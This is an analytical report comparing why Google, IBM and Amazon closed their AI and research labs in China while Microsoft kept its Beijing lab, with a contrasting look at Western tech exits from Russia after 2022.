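The centre had already lost both of its leaders by then. TechNode (2018) reported that Fei-Fei Li returned to Stanford University in about September 2018 and that Jia Li left two months later to work there on AI in health care. Neither left for a Chinese company, which is the kind of poaching Microsoft worries about. But Google had opened the centre to attract talent, and the two people most likely to help it do so left within a year.

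The political attacks came next. At the March 2019 hearing where General Dunford criticised Google, Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, said there was "a direct pipeline" from China's civilian technology to its military, according to Fox Business' *Trump says Google is committed to US not Chinese military*. By July, when Peter Thiel accused Google of treason, the Beijing lab was a major point of contention, TechNode (2019) reported. Karan Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs, told a Senate hearing that month that "we actually do very little today" in China. He also rejected claims that Chinese agents had infiltrated the company, according to The Express Tribune.

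The timing fits political pressure, and most other explanations fit badly. Google's parent company added about 20,000 employees in 2019, so it hardly needed the savings from closing a small lab. The American controls on AI chips for China came three years later. Google had also given up two large projects that might have made a Beijing lab more useful. It dropped Dragonfly, a planned search engine for China, after opposition from staff and politicians, and later scrapped plans for a cloud service there, according to Data Center Dynamics.

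On 29 July 2020, about seven months after the centre had supposedly closed, Representative Matt Gaetz told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company had an AI centre in China and was helping to improve a Chinese fighter aircraft. Pichai denied working with the Chinese military and said that Google's AI work in China was "limited to a handful of people working on open source projects", according to Fox News' *Rep. Gaetz questions Google about anti-cop business decisions*. In that report, Pichai does not say that Google had closed the centre, though that would have been the obvious reply.

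In written answers after the hearing, Google (2020) listed its main activities in mainland China as advertising, cloud services for Chinese companies operating abroad, and support for Android developers. It didn't list AI research. The "handful of people" may have been engineers who maintained free software, or the centre may have wound down more slowly than the note implies.

Political pressure on a lab that had already lost its leaders is the best available explanation for why Google closed the centre, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google didn't tell its critics about the closure, which is odd if it was meant to satisfy them. It may have kept quiet to avoid offending the Chinese government, since it still sold advertising to Chinese companies.

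### IBM

IBM shut its China Research Laboratory in Beijing in January 2021, after about 25 years. The closure got far less attention than the company's 2024 cuts in China. The lab had worked on cloud computing, data analysis and what IBM calls cognitive computing, for customers in fields such as energy and finance. According to Synced's *IBM Closes China Research Laboratory* (2021), IBM said it wanted to "transform the R&D layout in China" to support clients who were adopting AI and cloud services, a statement that describes a reorganisation but gives no reason for it.

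The sites that IBM closed in 2024 mostly did product development. The China Development Lab wrote application software, and the China Systems Lab worked on systems such as mainframe databases. An IBM employee said the first lab had more than 1,000 staff and the second had 695, nearly 1,700 in total, according to Caixin Global's *IBM Pulls R&D Units Out of China* (2024). Some employees lost access to the company's network on Friday 23 August and learned of the closure at a short online meeting the following Monday.

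*IBM to Shut China R&D Division, Impacting 1,000 Jobs* (Qian, 2024) quoted an industry source who said the closure would affect only software testers, because IBM had moved its real research and development to the United States years earlier. This is one person's view, and it is hard to reconcile with Caixin's description of the two labs. But even by Caixin's account, few of the 1,700 people were doing AI research.

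Jack Hergenrother, the IBM executive who led the online meeting, attributed the closure to stronger competition in China and a decline in IBM's infrastructure business, according to TechRadar's *IBM closes China R&D operations, cutting hundreds of jobs*. Tom's Hardware's *IBM shutters China R&D facilities, blaming declining infrastructure business* noted that IBM did not mention geopolitics when it explained the closure to staff.

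The sales figures support Hergenrother. IBM's revenue in China fell by 19.6 percent in 2023, while its revenue across the Asia-Pacific region rose by 1.6 percent, according to annual report figures cited by All About Industries. The reasons for the fall were partly political, though the pressure came more from Beijing than from Washington. From about 2013, the Chinese government ran a campaign called "De-IOE", which pushed state-owned companies and banks to replace products from the American suppliers IBM, Oracle and EMC. This threatened much of IBM's business in China, where its biggest customers had been state-owned companies in fields such as finance and energy.

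IBM still wanted the work done and told staff that it would move their functions to other countries, so falling sales in China don't fully explain the closures. According to a machine-written summary published with Caixin's later report on Amazon, many of the roles went to India and IBM's chief executive no longer considered China a strategic priority. *IBM Shuts Down China R&D Division* (Qian, 2025) reports that when IBM's Chinese research and development company formally closed in March 2025, IBM said that it had "completed its mission" and that IBM was integrating product development worldwide.

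A company that moves development work to India could be trying to save money, reduce political risk, or both. The decline of the company's business in China is much better documented than either motive.

### Amazon

Amazon and a scientist at its Shanghai lab gave different reasons for the lab's closure. The scientist, Wang Minjie, announced on 22 July 2025 that Amazon was disbanding the lab and blamed "the strategic adjustment between China and the United States". Amazon spokesman Brad Glasser said the company had "made the difficult business decision to eliminate some roles across particular teams".

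Amazon's Shanghai AI lab almost certainly closed. A source with direct knowledge confirmed the closure to AFP, and the lab's web page disappeared within days of Wang's post (AFP, *Amazon shuts down Shanghai AI lab*, 2025).

Several facts support cost cutting as the reason for the Shanghai closure. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had announced job cuts the week before, and Glasser's statement closely resembled the one the company had issued then. TechNode's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI research lab amid US China tensions* (2025) reported that AWS's revenue growth was slowing. Amazon had also been withdrawing from China for years. It closed its online marketplace there in 2019 and its Kindle bookshop in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon closes Shanghai AI research lab in latest cost-cutting move*.

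However, the known AWS cuts of the previous week included American teams in marketing and in training and certification, which have little in common with a research lab. Wang also claimed that the lab's software for graph neural networks had generated about $1 billion in revenue for Amazon, according to The Decoder's *AWS shuts its Shanghai AI lab*. If so, Amazon would have gained little by saving a small team's salaries.

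The $1 billion figure needs some caution because it comes from someone who had just lost a team they were proud of. It also measures revenue, not profit. Amazon can keep using the software without the people who wrote it, so even a very productive lab may look expendable once its main product is finished and free to download.

Both accounts could be true. Glasser's wording would fit almost any layoff, and a company that still does business in both countries has good reason not to mention politics. Wang knew the lab was closing but may have known only the reason managers gave. The phrase "strategic adjustment" could refer to American rules or to Amazon's own plans. Most likely, Amazon wanted to cut costs that summer, and the tension between the two countries made a small lab in Shanghai an easy choice to close.

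Caixin Global's *Amazon to Shut Down Shanghai AI Lab Amid Strategic Shift* (2025) described the Shanghai lab as AWS's last overseas AI lab. If AWS had already closed similar labs in friendly countries, such as those in Europe, cost cutting or consolidation would become the stronger explanation, but the article doesn't name any.

### Microsoft, which stayed

Microsoft has faced all five pressures, but in late 2026 its Beijing lab was still open and the company was advertising research jobs there. So no single pressure is enough to close an office.

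In 2023 Microsoft considered leaving the Chinese market. Some executives thought China brought too much geopolitical risk for too little return, according to a Reuters source cited by The Standard. China accounted for only about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue, which supported their view.

Microsoft made a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, personally negotiated the release with finance ministry officials. Several agencies adopted it, but sales disappointed the company. In 2017 the government introduced purchasing guidelines for "safe and reliable" products, and Microsoft says officials have not considered any foreign operating system to meet them. Reuters examined six government purchasing guides published between December 2023 and May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth included the special edition only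 with extra conditions.

People who spoke to Reuters said Microsoft stayed in China because it had built a profitable business helping companies such as ByteDance run their operations abroad, and because it believed it needed a presence in the country to hire engineers there.

Neither reason strictly requires a research lab. Microsoft could serve ByteDance with sales and cloud staff, and its much larger development organisation also hires engineers. Weise (2024), in *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China*, named Nadella and Brad Smith among the leaders who debated the lab's future. Senior defenders in Redmond, who could point to 25 years of results, may have done a good deal to keep the lab open. Google's centre had no comparable support after its founders left.

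Microsoft has meanwhile cut back the rest of its business in China. It has closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures there in five years, according to company filings, and five company sources described its strategy to Reuters as one of retreat. Most of this has happened quietly. Chen reports in *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai, signalling a broader pullback from China* that people working near Microsoft's separate Shanghai lab for AI and connected devices thought it had closed in January or February 2025. The story came out weeks later, after the company had removed its logo from the entrance.

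In April 2025 Microsoft also suspended some services to Chinese customers, including Sun Yat-sen University and the genetics company BGI Group. Trivium China's *Is Microsoft quiet-quitting China?* (2025) suggested, as a guess, that the company was trying to reduce its risk of breaking American sanctions. Sanctions compliance is a better explanation for cutting off particular customers than for closing a lab. A rumour spread the same month that Microsoft was shutting down entirely in China, but the company told Reuters that this was inaccurate, as Fidelity reported.

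The strongest evidence for legal limits comes from June 2026, when Microsoft told some Azure cloud staff in Beijing and Shanghai that their jobs would end on 6 July. Two sources estimated that the cuts would affect 200 to 400 people, Feng reported, and this was at least the third round in two years. Microsoft's AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou were unaffected. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure cloud jobs in China* (Constantin, 2026) described the cuts as "pointed rather than wholesale".

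Cloud staff depend more than other employees on moving customers' data across borders, which both governments have made harder. Those rules affect Microsoft's lab less because it mainly publishes research, and the company has kept it open. Microsoft did not cite the data rules as its reason, however, and said only that it had offered eligible employees an optional transfer.

Losing staff to Chinese companies has not closed the lab either. Alain Crozier, Microsoft's former head in China, told Reuters that the company had reduced departures by growing new businesses, such as serving ByteDance, and by offering staff opportunities abroad. But many senior engineers have since left for Chinese employers.

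### Comparing the cases

| Site | Company's stated reason | Other evidence | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Beijing centre, disbanded around the end of 2019 | None | Both leaders left in 2018; US officials attacked Google's work in China in 2019 | Political pressure on an already weakened lab, on circumstantial evidence |
| IBM's Beijing research lab, closed in January 2021 | Reorganising research to support Chinese clients | IBM had been withdrawing some research and development staff since 2018 | Shrinking Chinese business, on thin evidence |
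| IBM's two development labs, closed in 2024 | Competition and declining infrastructure business | Sales in China fell 19.6 percent in 2023; IBM moved the work abroad | Shrinking Chinese business, probably with cost cutting |
| Amazon's Shanghai lab, closed in July 2025 | A "difficult business decision" about roles | A scientist blamed US-China relations; AWS was cutting jobs elsewhere | Cost cutting, with politics making the lab an easy choice |
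| Microsoft Research Asia, still open | The company says it remains committed to China | Profitable Chinese clients, access to engineers, senior defenders | Its value to Microsoft has so far outweighed the risk |

A good business in China seems to help a company's research office there survive. Microsoft found a new source of Chinese customers and kept its lab, while IBM, which was losing customers, and Amazon, which had left the consumer market, closed theirs. Google is the exception, because it disbanded its lab despite a healthy business selling advertising to Chinese exporters. With only four companies, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

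American companies with no AI lab have also become less keen on China. The Standard reported that 52 percent of respondents to the American Chamber of Commerce in China's latest survey called China a top global investment priority, down from 62 percent in 2019. In June 2025 the bank Citigroup announced about 3,500 job cuts at its technology centres in Shanghai and Dalian, according to Caixin Global. Fears about AI research can't explain those cuts, so some of the AI labs might have closed even if nobody in Washington had complained.

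No company is known to have cited a security breach as a reason for closing one of these offices. Google cited cyberattacks and censorship when it withdrew its search engine from China in 2010, seven years before it opened the Beijing centre. Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested at the time that Google was overreacting.

A company might keep quiet about a theft. Since December 2023, American rules have required listed companies to report cyber incidents, but only those that matter to investors, and a theft from a small lab might not meet that test at a company as large as Amazon. Still, citing these closures as evidence of spying goes beyond what the companies have said and what anyone else has shown.

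### Russia after February 2022

The Western departures from Russia are examples of clearly political exits. Many technology companies suspended business in Russia within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. JetBrains, a Czech company that makes programming tools, suspended its research and development in Russia in March 2022. Intel, which had about 1,200 employees in the country, suspended operations in April. In May, Google's Russian subsidiary said it would file for bankruptcy because the authorities had seized its bank account and it could no longer pay its staff.

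These were mostly engineering and sales operations, so they are weak evidence of how an AI lab would fare. But their timing was very different from that of the closures in China, which were spread over more than five years and followed no single event. If Washington's hostility had been enough to drive companies out of China, we would expect more of them to have left together, perhaps after the chip controls of October 2022.

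IBM ended its research and development in both Russia and China but gave different reasons. When it wound down its Russian business in June 2022, its chief executive blamed the consequences of the war. In China two years later, the company cited competition and infrastructure sales. IBM could be frank about Russia because it was giving up its customers there, but it still hoped to sell to Chinese companies, so its silence about politics in China is weak evidence that politics played no part. Microsoft was vaguer even in Russia. It condemned the invasion when it suspended new sales in March 2022, but when it cut more than 400 jobs there in June, it cited the economic outlook.
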